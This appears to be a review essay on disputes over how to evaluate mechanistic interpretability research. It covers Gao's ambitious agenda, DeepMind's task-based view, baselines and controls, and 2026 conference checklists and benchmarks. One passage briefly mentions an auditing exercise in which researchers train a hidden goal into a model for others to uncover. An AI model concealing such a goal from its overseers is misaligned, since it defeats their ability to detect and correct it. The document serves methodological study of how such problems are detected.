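Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao compares less ambitious methods to looking for a software bug by printing a few values at a time, when a debugger that shows the program's whole state can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so a method that works for unknown reasons could fail without warning.

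On this view, a method can perform worse than a simple probe and still contribute to understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, adds that judging interpretability methods against methods that ignore a model's internals favors whichever ones outperform them, and these may not be the ones that explain the model. This is a good reason not to apply performance baselines to every claim, but claims of understanding still need controls, and Gao doesn't ask for an exemption.

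Gao proposes demanding tests of understanding. To check a feature's description, a researcher would replace the feature's real activations with those the description predicts and see whether the model still performs as well. To check a circuit, the researcher would test whether it is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions. Gao acknowledges that this creates an incentive problem, because a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than an earlier, looser one.

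Gao's main evidence of progress also needs a matched comparison. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, using a somewhat stricter test. But they trained new models to be sparse, whereas the 2022 study examined an existing one, which Gao notes makes the comparison harder. A fairer test would apply the same circuit search to a sparse model and an ordinary model that perform equally well on the same tasks.

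DeepMind and Gao agree that research needs feedback from measurements, but they disagree about which measurements should be decisive. DeepMind wants to judge even ambitious reverse engineering by its results on tasks, including tests of understanding. In one such test, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Another test is to predict how a small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. DeepMind asks for predictions like these from papers that offer an explanation, and for comparisons with baselines mainly from papers that propose a method.

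A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that anyone can fully understand a model, since a person can't hold all of its detail in mind and networks often compensate when a researcher removes a part. The commenter still wanted ambitious projects to continue as part of a broader portfolio. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes a middle position and credits the pragmatic side with insisting on real behaviour and data.

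The dispute is narrower than the two titles suggest, because different claims need different controls. A detector should be compared with logistic regression, and an explanation with a simpler explanation that makes the same predictions. If the hypothesis that the model tracks which words go together predicts every result as well as the hypothesis that it has a map, the experiment has not provided evidence for a map, however the explanation is eventually used.

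### What venues asked for in 2026

Formal requirements lagged behind these proposals. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist, which Korznikov and colleagues print with their paper. The checklist covers error bars or similar information, what variation they capture, and how the authors chose their settings. Baselines appear only in a request for scripts that reproduce the results of "the new proposed method and baselines", so a paper could satisfy every item with a weak baseline.

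The checklist also relies on authors to assess themselves. Korznikov and colleagues answer that they report averages and standard deviations across runs for all metrics, but according to a figure caption in the same paper, they ran the interpretability test only once.

Benchmarks have changed more concretely. SAEBench added the 113-dataset probing test after its original publication, and Chanin advises researchers to stop using two of the suite's other tests. Neither the addition nor the advice requires papers to include a particular baseline.

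Several papers from 2026 call for common standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None meets all three criteria, though probing meets the reproducibility criterion, which SAEs fail. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes shared guidelines that experts would revise as they review studies. In response to the objection that some questions are hard to assess objectively, it asks only for minimal practices and, where a study can't follow them, an estimate of the uncertainty.

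In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reported that the field still lacked standardised evaluation and established reporting practices. The survey proposes judging methods on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. It does not list comparison with a simpler method as a criterion.
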